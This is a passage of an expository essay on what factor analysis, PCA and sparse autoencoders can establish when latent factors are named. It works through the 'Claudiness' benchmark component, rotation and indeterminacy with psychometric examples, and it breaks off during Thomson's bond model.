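# Naming latent factors and features: what statistical decomposition can and cannot establish

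## Finding a component and saying what it is

Factor analysis and related statistical methods describe many correlated measurements with a few underlying quantities. Psychologists developed them for mental tests and later applied them to personality questionnaires, which produced the Big Five personality factors. AI researchers now use similar methods on the test results of AI models and on the numbers inside neural networks. The method returns a table of numbers, and a person (or, lately, a language model) attaches labels such as "extraversion", "general capability" or "Byzantine Empire". The statistics support some part of such a label and the rest has to come from somewhere else, but it is often unclear from a published result which part is which.

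A compact example is Greg Burnham's 2025 post for the research organisation Epoch AI, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. Burnham started with a table of AI models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Epoch AI had assembled the table for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combined 39 benchmarks into one number per model. He kept the benchmarks created in 2023 or later and the models with at least eight scores. Burnham doesn't say how many models passed this filter, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used essentially the same data with a looser filter and had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible scores. Burnham's table had gaps too, which he filled with estimates from the five most similar entries. If the models most similar to a given model are from the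 same family, this step fills its gaps with scores typical of that family.

The columns of the table are far from independent. A correlation measures how closely two sets of measurements rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a separate analysis of 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. Some of this correlation is due to the models' ages. A model from 2019 ranks below one from 2025 on nearly everything, so benchmarks that cover many years tend to agree.

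Principal component analysis (PCA) condenses such a table. A component is a weighted sum of the columns, so that each model gets a component score

$$t = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

where $x_1$ is the model's result on the first benchmark and $w_1$ is the weight of that benchmark. PCA chooses the weights that spread the models out as much as possible, with the squared weights adding up to one. It then looks for a second set of weights that captures as much as possible of the remaining variance (the usual measure of spread) under the condition that the new component is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

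The first component captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, down to 0.19 for the hardest tier of the maths benchmark FrontierMath among the twelve benchmarks that Burnham lists. A model that does well on more or less anything scores high on it, and Burnham called it general capability. For the second component he reported a comparison with chance instead of a percentage. Set beside the components of random data of the same shape, it was "borderline significant", and all the later ones looked like noise. These seven benchmarks carry about 81% of its squared weight:

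| Benchmark | What a model has to do | Weight on the second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Navigate desktop software | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operate a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Build factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level maths problems | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predict simple physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
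| VideoMME | Answer questions about videos | −0.35 |

PCA computes a component from the measurements, so the component is a composite and need not correspond to any single thing in the world. Factor analysis instead treats each measurement as depending on something unobserved. With one factor, the model is $x_i = l_i f + e_i$, where $f$ is the factor, the loading $l_i$ is the strength of the dependence, and $e_i$ is whatever is peculiar to that measurement, including error. PCA therefore tries to account for all the variance in the measurements, while factor analysis tries to account only for the variance they share. Although the two methods often produce similar numbers on strongly correlated data, and researchers speak loosely of "loadings" in both, only the factor analysis equation has the form of a claim about causes.

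### Claude, or what Claude is good at

Burnham first used the second component's weights to interpret it as a skill profile, good at agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps, and bad at vision and perhaps at maths. He showed it to a colleague, who said "it's Claude", referring to Anthropic's model family. The component scores supported this, since the five highest belonged to two versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5 and to Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. So Burnham named the component "Claudiness". He added a reason from outside the table, that the pattern fits the public's sense of Anthropic's priorities, so the company seems to be making Claude this way on purpose.

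The five lowest scores also came from a single developer's models, OpenAI's, which ranged from the small GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5. The sign of a component is arbitrary. Multiplying every weight by −1 gives exactly as good a fit and puts OpenAI's models on top, so the scores supported the name "GPT-ness" as much as "Claudiness".

Ho and colleagues use a third wording, strong coding with poor vision and maths, which doesn't quite match the weights. SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software and the obvious coding benchmark in the set, is not among the seven in the table above, so its weight is at most about 0.26 in either direction. Most of the positive weight is on tests of operating computers and running errands in a simulated office. Claude is probably strong at coding all the same, and Ho and colleagues had separate evidence for this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench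 Verified than their one-number index predicted, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which tests models on images. Their description of the component therefore includes what they knew about Claude from other evidence.

The choice of name affects what we expect from new models. If the component is a family resemblance, the next Claude should score high on it whatever Anthropic has been working on, and there is no particular reason to expect a high or low score from a Google model. If it is a profile of skills, any model trained mainly for agentic work should score high, whoever trains it, and the next Claude should score lower if Anthropic puts more effort into maths and vision. Any model with this profile scores high by arithmetic, but which models will have the profile is an open question. In the 2025 data, the models at the top of the list fitted both descriptions,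 so more calculations on the same table would not have distinguished the two interpretations.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compared each Claude model's general index with indices built only from maths or only from software benchmarks. The advantage in software had held across most generations, but the maths deficit seemed to be shrinking, with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both within one point of their general level. A month later, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Claude Fable 5 took first place on a corrected version of FrontierMath, with 88% on Tier 4. An audit had found errors in 42% of the original problems, so the label "bad at maths" had rested partly on a faulty benchmark, although the correction left the ranking of models much the same.

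Ranking first in maths does not by itself rule out Claudiness, because the component measures a model's strengths relative to its general level. The contrast between the companies was still visible in September 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the general index, 170 on maths and 164 on software, and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 overall and 167 on software. None of these figures is a score on Burnham's component, and software engineering is only related to the agentic tasks that define it. But they suggest that Claude models are still relatively strong in software, while relative weakness in maths is becoming less typical of them.

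"General capability" also has a rival interpretation, model size, though it sounds like a safer name than "Claudiness". Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted factor models to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, and found a dominant factor that appears to be a stand-in for model size (the number of adjustable parameters in the network). A factor model that represented size separately fitted better, and the dominant factor disappeared. Kearns worked with different data, so this does not settle what Epoch AI's first component is. The comparison required knowing the size of each language model, which is not in the table of scores.

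### The same step inside a neural network

A language model converts text into lists of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer. The lists produced at each layer are called activations. Researchers want to split activations into features, which are parts that each carry one piece of information. The usual view is that single units of the network make poor features, because one unit tends to respond to several unrelated things.

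A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that attempts the split. It converts a list of activations $x$ into another list $z$, which is usually much longer but has only a few entries above zero at any one time, and then rebuilds $x$ from $z$ as well as it can. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a common form of the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

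$$L = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the error of the rebuilt list $\hat{x}$. The second penalizes activity by adding up the sizes of the entries of $z$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. (Many recent SAEs drop the second term and keep only the few largest entries.) Each entry of $z$ is a latent, the usual candidate for a feature. If $z is short, there is no penalty and only linear steps are allowed, PCA gives the best possible reconstruction. PCA describes every row with the same few components, whereas an SAE has thousands of latents and uses a handful for each piece of text.

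Burnham could start from the benchmark table's readable column headings, such as "OSWorld" and "VideoMME", but activations have no such headings. To name a latent, researchers mostly look at the rows, which are the texts on which it is most active, and they often have a language model do this. Burnham also used the rows when he supported his colleague's remark with the models at the top and bottom of the list.

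More than one label can fit the texts that activate a latent. Peng and colleagues show a latent from an SAE trained on congressional speeches, labeled "Criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress". Some of the texts that activate it fit that label well, but one is the old saying that evil triumphs when good men do nothing, and another only proposes to "do something" to raise an amount. "Talk of doing something or nothing" would cover most of the examples about as well. The two labels would apply differently to a speech that praises a committee for finally doing something, or to one that scolds Congress for inaction without any such phrase.

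Peng and colleagues define a feature as a numerical value and a concept as a characteristic that one can describe in words. They call getting from features to concepts "a separate challenge" from training the SAE. Philosophers similarly distinguish a vehicle, the physical or numerical state that carries information, from its content, which is what that state is about.

### The argument in steps

Benchmark components and SAE latents invite the same argument:

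1. A decomposition takes only numbers and returns only numbers: weights or loadings for the columns, and scores for the rows.
2. More than one meaning is compatible with those numbers.
3. So whoever assigns one meaning rather than another needs further evidence.

In the first step, PCA used only the numbers in Burnham's table, although the table also contained names. Shuffling the column headings would leave the weights the same but attach them to other words. Epoch AI's own index shows how little such output means by itself. Ho and colleagues model a score as $\sigma(\alpha(C - D))$, an S-shaped function of a model's capability $C$ minus a benchmark's difficulty $D$, with a slope $\alpha$. Adding the same amount to every $C$ and $D$ changes no predicted score, so they had to fix the zero point by hand, at the difficulty of a benchmark called WinoGrande. Epoch AI says a value on the index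 is "an abstract number" until one converts it back into expected benchmark results.

The second step, naming the component, needs defending case by case. Labelled data do rule out many names. Nobody could call Burnham's second component "good at video", and a bad enough label for a latent will fail on the first few texts it is checked against. But more than one serious candidate tends to remain plausible, as "Claude" and "agentic but weak at vision" both did for Burnham's component.

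Further evidence can enter at three places, and the first is the choice of axes. Claudiness is uncorrelated with general capability because PCA makes all its components uncorrelated. A different rule would have produced different axes from the same data, a change statisticians call a rotation. The choice of models and tests also matters. The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers with a rival method of evaluation, point out that a skill which nearly all models of a generation share, or nearly all lack, produces no variance and so never shows up as a factor. One study of language models found three factors, another found one, and Burnham found two components. The team attribute these differences to shifting sets of models and narrow sets of tests.

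Epoch AI inferred a cause from its correlations, telling newsletter readers that they point to "a common factor driving AI capabilities". Burnham was more careful and described two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers pay to improve all of them at once because customers want them all. The scores would look roughly the same in both. Burnham took Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, but thought developers' spending on specialised training data, which the table doesn't record, was stronger evidence.

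Finally, people who agree on the axis and its cause can still choose different labels for it, such as "agentic", "coding" or "Claude", and each label implies a different prediction about models that nobody has tested yet. Tracy (1990) argues in *Treating factor interpretations as hypotheses*, which is about psychological scales, that interpreting a factor produces a hypothesis that needs testing, but that researchers often accept it on an expert's judgment after the fact, and that some published scales have the wrong name as a result. "It's Claude" was also a judgment made after the fact. It was a good one, but it still needed to be tested on the next few Claude models.

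## Why the same correlations fit different factors

Burnham found a general component first and then a contrast between kinds of benchmark, a pattern that comes partly from the method. When all the correlations in a table are positive, every column has a weight of the same sign in PCA's first component. Each later component must then have weights of mixed signs, because it has to be orthogonal to the first. So PCA produces a general component followed by contrasts for any such table, whatever produced the correlations. The axes can also be rotated without changing how well they fit the correlations, and psychologists and statisticians have argued since the 1930s about what this means for interpreting them.

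With several factors, the one-factor equation becomes

$$x = \Lambda f + e$$

Here $x$ holds one person's scores on all the items, $f$ holds that person's values on the factors, and $\Lambda$ is the table of loadings, with a row for each item and a column for each factor. The leftover parts in $e$ are uncorrelated with the factors and with each other. Let $\Phi$ be the table of covariances among the factors (a covariance is a correlation before standardizing), and let $\Psi$ have the variances of the leftover parts on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The model then implies these covariances among the items, where the raised $\top$ means swapping rows and columns:

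$$\Sigma = \Lambda\Phi\Lambda^{\top} + \Psi$$

Fitting the model means looking for loadings that bring $\Sigma$ close to the covariances in the data. But take any square table $T$ that has an inverse, and replace $\Lambda$ by $\Lambda T$ and $f$ by $T^{-1}f$. Each person's scores stay as they were, because

$$(\Lambda T)(T^{-1}f) + e = \Lambda f + e$$

The covariances among the new factors are $T^{-1}\Phi(T^{-1})^{\top}$, and when we put these into the formula for $\Sigma$ the $T$s cancel again:

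$$(\Lambda T)\,T^{-1}\Phi(T^{-1})^{\top}\,(\Lambda T)^{\top} + \Psi = \Lambda\Phi\Lambda^{\top} + \Psi$$

Collecting more respondents doesn't help, since the two versions would agree even if we had everyone's answers.

### Four questionnaire items

Suppose people rate how talkative, sociable, hard-working and tidy they are. The table gives three sets of loadings for their answers.

| Item | General | Contrast | Trait A | Trait B | Trait A, oblique | Trait B, oblique |
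|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Sociable | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Hard-working | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Tidy | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.81 |

Because the general factor and the contrast are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1, the correlation between two items is the product of their loadings on the general factor plus the product of their loadings on the contrast. Talkative and sociable correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.65, and so do hard-working and tidy. Items from different pairs, such as talkative and tidy, correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.33.

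Rotating both axes by 45 degrees (and reversing one, which doesn't affect the correlations) changes the loadings of the first two items to (0.7 + 0.4)/√2 ≈ 0.78 and (0.7 − 0.4)/√2 ≈ 0.21. The other two items get the same loadings in the opposite order. The correlation is still 0.78² + 0.21² ≈ 0.65 within a pair and 2 × 0.78 × 0.21 ≈ 0.33 across pairs. Each item's leftover variance is still 0.35.

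Readers could interpret the same people's answers differently depending on which factors they saw. Someone who saw only the general factor and the contrast might say that people differ in how energetic they are, or in how favourably they describe themselves, and that people at the same level lean towards either company or order. If shown only traits A and B, that person would probably call them sociability and orderliness and treat them as separate traits.

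These two versions keep the factors uncorrelated, so the rotation between them is orthogonal. An oblique rotation lets the factors correlate. In the last two columns, each item loads on only one factor, at 0.81, and the two factors correlate at 0.51, so the correlation between items from different pairs is 0.81 × 0.51 × 0.81 ≈ 0.33. This version looks the simplest, but what all four items share is now in $\Phi$, as a correlation between sociability and orderliness that still needs explaining.

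The example also has a weakness unrelated to rotation. As Steiger points out in *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's*, data on four items never determine the leftover variances $\Psi$ in a two-factor model. We can rotate the factors so that hard-working and tidy load 0.81 on one and zero on the other. Talkative and sociable then each load 0.41 on the first factor, which accounts for 0.17 of the correlation between them. Their loadings on the second factor only have to multiply to the remaining 0.48, so they could be 0.69 and 0.69, or 0.86 and 0.56. With the unequal pair, talkative is an excellent measure with a leftover variance of about 0.1, while about half of sociable's variance is noise, and an analyst looking for a name would give much more attention to talkative. Steiger's rule is that the data almost certainly determine $\Psi$ when $(p - m)^2 > p + m$, where $p$ is the number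 of items and $m$ the number of factors. Real questionnaires usually have enough items to satisfy this, but they still have the rotation problem.

### Simple structure

Louis Thurstone, who developed factor analysis with several factors, wanted axes that stood for scientifically meaningful categories, and he proposed to find them by looking for zeros in the loading table. He thought a good rotation makes each test depend on as few factors as possible, and he called the result simple structure. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) reprints the five rules he gave in 1947. Every row of the table should have at least one zero, and every column should have at least as many zeros as there are factors. For any two columns, several tests should have a zero in one and not in the other, and only a few tests should load on both. With four or more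 factors, many tests should also have zeros in both.

Thurstone checked these rules by eye. He plotted the loadings for each pair of factors and looked for two streaks of points running out from the origin, one along each axis, with little in between. If the points filled a circle evenly, he thought one would be unconvinced "no matter where the axes are drawn", unless some interpretation happened to seem right.

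Computers now do this search. The most popular method, varimax, published by Henry Kaiser in 1958, chooses the orthogonal rotation that makes the squared loadings within each column vary as much as possible. For the four items, the squared loadings are all 0.49 on the general factor and all 0.16 on the contrast, so this version scores zero, the lowest possible value. The version with traits A and B scores about 0.16, the highest that any orthogonal rotation of these loadings can reach. Varimax would therefore return the two traits even if a general influence and a contrast had produced the answers, because a factor that loads evenly on every item adds nothing to the score.

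One argument for treating simplicity as evidence that the axes are right, and not only as a convenience, is that most tables don't have a simple structure. If the points fill a circle, no rotation will produce many zeros, so clear streaks in a plot reflect something about the items that the method did not put there. A very sparse solution is also often unique, as Rohe and Zeng note by analogy with systems of equations that have too many unknowns, where only one of the many solutions may have mostly zeros. Two analysts who look for it will then reach the same solution.

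The strength of this argument depends on how many items lie along the same lines. Our four items give it hardly any support, because they point in only two directions, and we can always draw an axis through each of two directions. Thirty items along the same two lines would be much more surprising, but we would have to ask who chose them. A psychologist who writes fifteen questions about parties and fifteen about filing will see two lines. Adding questions about organizing parties will start to fill the gap between them. Steiger complains that once computers made rotation easy, people forgot to ask why one would expect simple structure.

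The pattern in which each item loads on a single factor is often absent from real data, or present only roughly. *Rotation to Sparse Loadings Using Lp Losses and Related Inference Problems* discusses a 50-item Big Five questionnaire whose designers meant each item to measure one factor. Researchers who analyse people's answers often find items that load on several factors.

### The case for a general factor

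Psychiatric diagnoses all correlate positively, so a person with one is more likely to have any of the others. To show how rotation affects the factors extracted from such data, Pettersson (2023), in *Opportunities of measuring hierarchical models of psychopathology*, used the records of 414,595 Swedish men. He extracted two factors from eight diagnoses made before the men's conscription examination, at about 18, and rotated them in three ways. Varimax keeps the factors uncorrelated, Geomin is an oblique method, which allows them to correlate, and the third rotation follows the principal components. "Internalizing" covers problems such as depression and anxiety, and "externalizing" covers problems such as drug abuse and defiance. The table shows the loadings of half of the diagnoses and, in its last column, each factor's correlation with antidepressant prescriptions up to 11 years later.

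| Factor | Depression | Bipolar disorder | Drug abuse | Oppositional defiant disorder | Later antidepressants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varimax, internalizing | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Varimax, externalizing | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Geomin, internalizing | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Geomin, externalizing | −0.03 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| Principal components, general | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
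| Principal components, internalizing against externalizing | 0.44 | 0.08 | −0.15 | −0.30 | 0.18 |

The pattern in the four-item example also appears in these real data. The varimax loadings and the loadings in the last two rows both imply a correlation of 0.49 between depression and oppositional defiant disorder.

Pettersson prefers the factors in the last two rows for a clinical reason. Both simple-structure factors correlate positively with later antidepressant use, and patients who score high on one scale of this kind tend to score high on the others, so the scores don't help much in identifying what is wrong with a particular patient. Once the general factor accounts for what the diagnoses share, the remaining axis separates people better. Among men with the same general score, those who leaned towards internalizing problems were more likely to get antidepressants later, and those who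 leaned towards externalizing problems were less likely to.

Rotating the factors may well be useful at a clinic, but it only redistributes predictive power among them and adds no information. When factors are uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with the outcome add up to the share of its variance that they predict together. That share is 0.43² + 0.16² ≈ 0.21 for varimax and 0.41² + 0.18² ≈ 0.20 for the general factor and its contrast.

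Pettersson accepts that the rotations are mathematically equivalent, and he calls his two main arguments non-empirical. One is that once the general factor is separated out, each end of the remaining axes tends to go with some good things and some bad ones, so a patient's score on them is less stigmatizing. I think this is a good reason to choose these axes, but it has no bearing on whether they correspond to anything real.

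His other argument concerns questionnaires that people fill in about themselves. In the 1960s the psychologist Allen Edwards gave people sets of four words such as *stingy*, *thrifty*, *generous* and *extravagant*, in which being good or bad varies separately from how freely one spends. The first principal component followed good and bad and ignored the spending. People at its unfavourable end described themselves as both stingy and extravagant, and as both distrustful and gullible. It is hard to imagine a way of behaving that fits all these pairs at once. Pettersson concludes that one should measure this dimension separately, since it does predict outcomes such as suicide attempts and overdoses. The same finding is awkward for the usual name, "general psychopathology", because in self-reports the factor may partly be a tendency to describe oneself badly. (The Swedish diagnoses came from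 registers, so this doubt applies less to them.)

Some critics argue that the general factor is unstable. Watts and colleagues removed one scale at a time from a set of parents' ratings of their children and compared the general factor before and after, using a congruence coefficient that is 1 for proportional loadings. The coefficient fell as low as 0.11. In response, Pettersson (2025), in *On the psychometric properties and genomic etiology of the general factor*, reports coefficients between 0.99 and 1.0 across four birth cohorts of Swedish men. He also concedes that this coefficient can overstate the similarity of factors whose loadings all have the same sign, and the plain correlations between the loadings were lower, from 0.57 to 0.95. Even perfect replication would not settle which rotation to choose, because if the correlations among the diagnoses are the same in every cohort, the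 internalizing and externalizing factors replicate as well as the general one does.

### The scores a factor leaves open

Even if researchers agree on the axes and know every loading exactly, they can't work out how much of the factor each person has. Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, explains this with four tests that load 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on a single factor. This problem is separate from rotation, because with one factor there is nothing to rotate.

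The best estimate of the factor from the tests is a weighted sum of the test scores, $\hat f$. Let $\rho$ be its correlation with the factor. If the factor has a variance of 1, the estimate has a variance of only $\rho^2$, and the factor must contain a further part $u$ that makes up the difference:

$$f = \hat f + u, \qquad \mathrm{var}(\hat f) = \rho^2, \qquad \mathrm{var}(u) = 1-\rho^2$$

The model requires $u$ to be uncorrelated with all the tests. Apart from that it may be anything with the right variance, so $f^* = \hat f - u$ is just as good a factor. It has the same loadings, and the leftover parts $e$ adjust so that every test score comes out as before. The correlation between the two factors is

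$$\mathrm{corr}(f, f^*) = \rho^2 - (1-\rho^2) = 2\rho^2 - 1$$

Louis Guttman published this minimum correlation between equally valid factors in 1955. Even when $\rho$ is 0.9, two sets of scores that fit equally well can correlate as low as 0.62. When $\rho$ is 0.7, they can correlate at −0.02, which makes a person's score in one set nearly useless for predicting their score in the other. In Johnson's example, $\rho$ is 0.86 and the minimum is 0.48. He adds that the test scores don't determine the shape of the distribution either. Depending on the choice of $u$, the same test scores can fit a symmetric spread of ability or one with a small group of exceptionally able people.

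The estimate $\hat f$ is a weighted sum of the tests, and Johnson proves that no such sum can be a factor. The factor and the four leftover parts are all uncorrelated with one another, so they need five independent dimensions, but four tests span only four. A factor that accounts for all the correlations therefore cannot have scores that the data determine. A principal component has exact scores, but it is a weighted sum of the tests and leaves correlated residuals.

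People usually name a factor from its loadings. Steiger describes the opposing view, that a name should come from the weights that produce $\hat f$, the only part of the factor that anyone can compute. In the example with four questionnaire items, trait A loads 0.78 on talkative and sociable and 0.21 on hard-working and tidy, which suggests sociability with some orderliness. The weights for estimating it are 0.50 for the first two items and −0.07 for the other two, so being tidy slightly lowers a person's estimated score on trait A, although tidiness loads positively on the trait. Steiger says the two patterns are usually similar, and the disagreement here is small, but it would matter to someone who used the small positive loadings to choose a name.

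Psychologists disagree about how serious a problem this indeterminacy is. Waller (2023), in *Breaking Our Silence on Factor Score Indeterminacy*, notes that few textbooks mention it, and standard software prints the estimate $\hat f$ without a warning. Michael Maraun (1996) took the most extreme position. In his view, a common factor of some tests is simply any variable that satisfies the model's equations. Whenever the model fits, infinitely many variables do, and he considers it a mistake to imagine one true factor behind the data because that idea comes from metaphors, not from the model.

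McDonald (1974) had already argued the opposite. He regarded the factor as a single unobservable variable, uniquely defined even though its values are uncertain. On this view, Guttman's minimum compares the factor with alternatives that don't exist, and the right measure is the older one, how well the tests predict the factor. When $\rho$ is 0.7, the tests leave about half of the factor's variance unexplained, but psychologists are used to measurement this poor. Maraun's critics also pointed out that his argument would invalidate item response theory, the family of models behind many standardized tests, along with most other psychological measurement.

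Stanley Mulaik's defence was to add more tests. He was right that $\rho$ rises towards 1 and the rival factors converge if the new tests measure the same factor. Ward, in *Factor Indeterminacy in Generalizability Theory*, gives an example where every item measures the same thing and a single item has a reliability of 0.25. The lowest possible correlation between rival factors is then −0.20 with two items, about 0.54 with ten and 0.82 with thirty. Steiger attacks the assumption that the new tests measure the same factor. Nobody knows this about tests that haven't been analysed yet, and if a new test doesn't fit, the researcher can always say that it came from the wrong domain. In Johnson's example, four tasks require people to rotate objects in their heads, and we add a fifth that asks which way they would be facing after a walk through a town. There may be no answer to whether the new factor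 is still mental rotation, now better measured, or spatial reasoning more broadly.

I think Maraun and McDonald describe different situations. If a factor represents something that exists apart from the tests, it has one set of true values, and McDonald is right to speak of measurement error. Maraun is right that there is nothing further to be uncertain about if the factor is defined only by the tests and the equations. The equations look the same in both situations, and whether the factor represents something that exists apart from the tests is a question about causes.

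The size of the problem varies a lot. Johnson warns that many correlations in intelligence research lie between 0.3 and 0.6, and that if $\rho$ is also in that range, rival factors can be negatively correlated. But $\rho$ is usually much higher than the correlations between single tests. Ten tests that each load 0.6 on a factor correlate with one another at only 0.36, yet they give a $\rho$ of 0.92 and a minimum correlation between rival factors of 0.70. The problem is mainly with minor factors, which depend on a few weak items. In the four-item example, the minimum is 0.70 for the general factor and only 0.29 for the contrast.

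### What stronger assumptions buy

Everything so far has used only correlations, which discard much of the information in the data. The discarded part can sometimes fix the axes.

In a hypothetical population, one person in ten is very sociable and one in ten is very orderly, independently of each other, and everyone else is average on both traits. On a plot of the two traits, nearly everyone away from the centre lies on one axis or the other. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives a general factor and a contrast between the traits. These are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent, because anyone with a moderately raised general score must lean strongly towards one trait. A researcher who looked only at correlations would miss this, but the plot would show that the points lie along the original axes.

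The trick fails if the factors follow the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Two independent Gaussian factors with equal variance form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, and no other independent variables do, by a theorem of James Clerk Maxwell. Rohe and Zeng use this theorem to explain why varimax has worked better in practice than textbook writers expected. They measure departure from the bell curve by kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a Gaussian variable and higher for one with heavier tails. If the factors are independent and each has a kurtosis above 3, varimax recovers them from unlimited data, up to their order and signs. Rohe and Zeng also prove that any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, has a kurtosis above 3. So when Thurstone looked for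 zeros, he was unknowingly checking whether the data could determine the rotation.

Rohe and Zeng took 300,000 *New York Times* articles and recorded which of about 100,000 words each contained. Plots of the leading principal components had clear streaks at odd angles, and varimax rotated the streaks onto the axes. This is a much better reason to treat simplicity as evidence than the fact that sparse tables are easier to read. But the factors have to be independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated, and the oblique traits in our example, with their correlation of 0.51, would not meet it. If the zeros are in the loadings and not in people's scores, the assumption is about the sample of items, so it again depends on who chose them.

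Nearly Gaussian factors also need a lot of data. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) gives a sample size sufficient for varimax to recover the rotation, and part of it grows with $1/(\kappa-3)^2$, where $\kappa$ is the kurtosis. If the kurtosis is ten times closer to 3, that part is a hundred times larger, though a better proof might lower the requirement.

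Independent component analysis (ICA) relies on non-Gaussian factors, which it calls sources. In its basic form, the measurements are mixtures of independent sources, with no leftover parts and no more sources than measurements. The data then determine the sources, apart from their order, sign and scale, as long as at most one is Gaussian. With two or more Gaussian sources, one could rotate them to get different independent sources that fit the data equally well. Basic ICA also removes the uncertainty about scores, because without leftover parts one can undo the mixing exactly.

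All of this holds for linear models, in which each measurement is a weighted sum of the factors. In machine learning, disentanglement means using neural networks to do something similar for nonlinear mixtures, such as recovering an object's position, colour and lighting from images alone. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that this is impossible without further assumptions about the model or the data. For any set of independent sources, there are infinitely many other independent sets with the same distribution in which each source is a mixture of all the original ones.

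The proof starts by stretching each source until it is Gaussian, which a nonlinear function can always do for a continuous variable. The sources then form a round cloud, so rotating them doesn't change their distribution. Undoing the stretching after the rotation gives new sources with the same distribution as the old ones, though each depends on all of the old ones. A suitably adjusted network turns these new sources into the same images. Non-Gaussian sources therefore don't make the answer unique when the model allows unrestricted nonlinear mixing. To get unique answers from nonlinear models, researchers add something, such as a restriction on the kinds of mixing allowed or an extra measurement like the time at which each image was taken. Sparse autoencoders rely on a sparsity assumption instead, and how far it determines their latents is partly an empirical question.

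Suppose the traits behind the questionnaire answers are independent and far from Gaussian, the sample is huge, and the analysis identifies an axis along which talkative and sociable people score high. A psychologist could still call it sociability, a wish for attention, or having plenty of free evenings. To choose between them, the psychologist would have to ask these people something new, such as whether they mind when nobody notices them at a party.

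## Whether a factor is a cause

Asking talkative people whether they mind going unnoticed at a party is worthwhile only if a single trait makes them both talkative and sociable. Charles Spearman made the same kind of assumption about intelligence when he introduced factor analysis in 1904. People who did well on one mental test tended to do well on the others, and he attributed this to a single ability, general intelligence or $g$. On this common-cause reading, the equation $x_i = l_i f + e_i$ summarizes the scores and also implies that raising a person's $f$ by one unit would raise their expected score on test $i$ by $l_i$.

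The main prediction of this reading is local independence, which means that the measurements should no longer correlate among people with the same value on the factor. If general intelligence is all that vocabulary and mental arithmetic have in common, then vocabulary does not predict skill at arithmetic among equally intelligent people, because their scores differ only in the uncorrelated leftover parts $e$.

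Nobody can pick out people with equal values of $f$, since $f$ is unobserved, but the prediction has a consequence that researchers can check. With a single factor, two standardized tests correlate at the product of their loadings, so any four tests should satisfy

$$r_{12}r_{34} = r_{13}r_{24} = r_{14}r_{23}$$

Each of these products equals $l_1l_2l_3l_4$. If they clearly differ, no single cause with linear effects produced all the correlations. If they agree, a common cause is possible but not certain. Van Bork, Wijsen and Rhemtulla (2017) explain in *Toward a Causal Interpretation of the Common Factor Model* that some other causal structure can always account for the same data. In their simplest example, $B$ may cause both $A$ and $C$, or $A$ may cause $B$, which then causes $C$. Either way, $A$ and $C$ become independent once $B$ is fixed, so a table of correlations supports both structures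 equally. An experiment that changed $B$ would distinguish the two structures, because $A$ would change only if $B$ is its cause.

Experiments of this kind are difficult when $B$ is a latent variable. Getting people drunk would probably lower their scores on an intelligence test, but we could not tell from the scores whether the alcohol had lowered their intelligence or only interfered with their answers.

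### Other ways to get the same correlations

Godfrey Thomson published the best-known alternative to Spearman's explanation in 1916. He supposed that the mind has many small independent abilities, or bonds, and that each test draws on a random sample of them.

Suppose there are 10,000 bonds, each with a variance of 1, and that a test score is the sum of the bonds the test uses. The first test uses 6,400 bonds, the second 4,900 and the third 3,600. Because the bonds are independent, the variance of a score is simply the number of bonds in it, so the standard deviations are 80, 70 and 60. If chance decides which bonds each test uses, about 64% of the 4,900 bonds in the second test will also be in the first, which makes 3,136 shared bonds. Only shared bonds add to the covariance, so the correlation is 3,136/(80 × 70) = 0.56. In general, with $N$ bonds and shares $p_i$ and $p_j$,

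$$r_{ij} = \frac{p_ip_jN}{\sqrt{p_iN}\sqrt{p_jN}} = \sqrt{p_ip_j}$$

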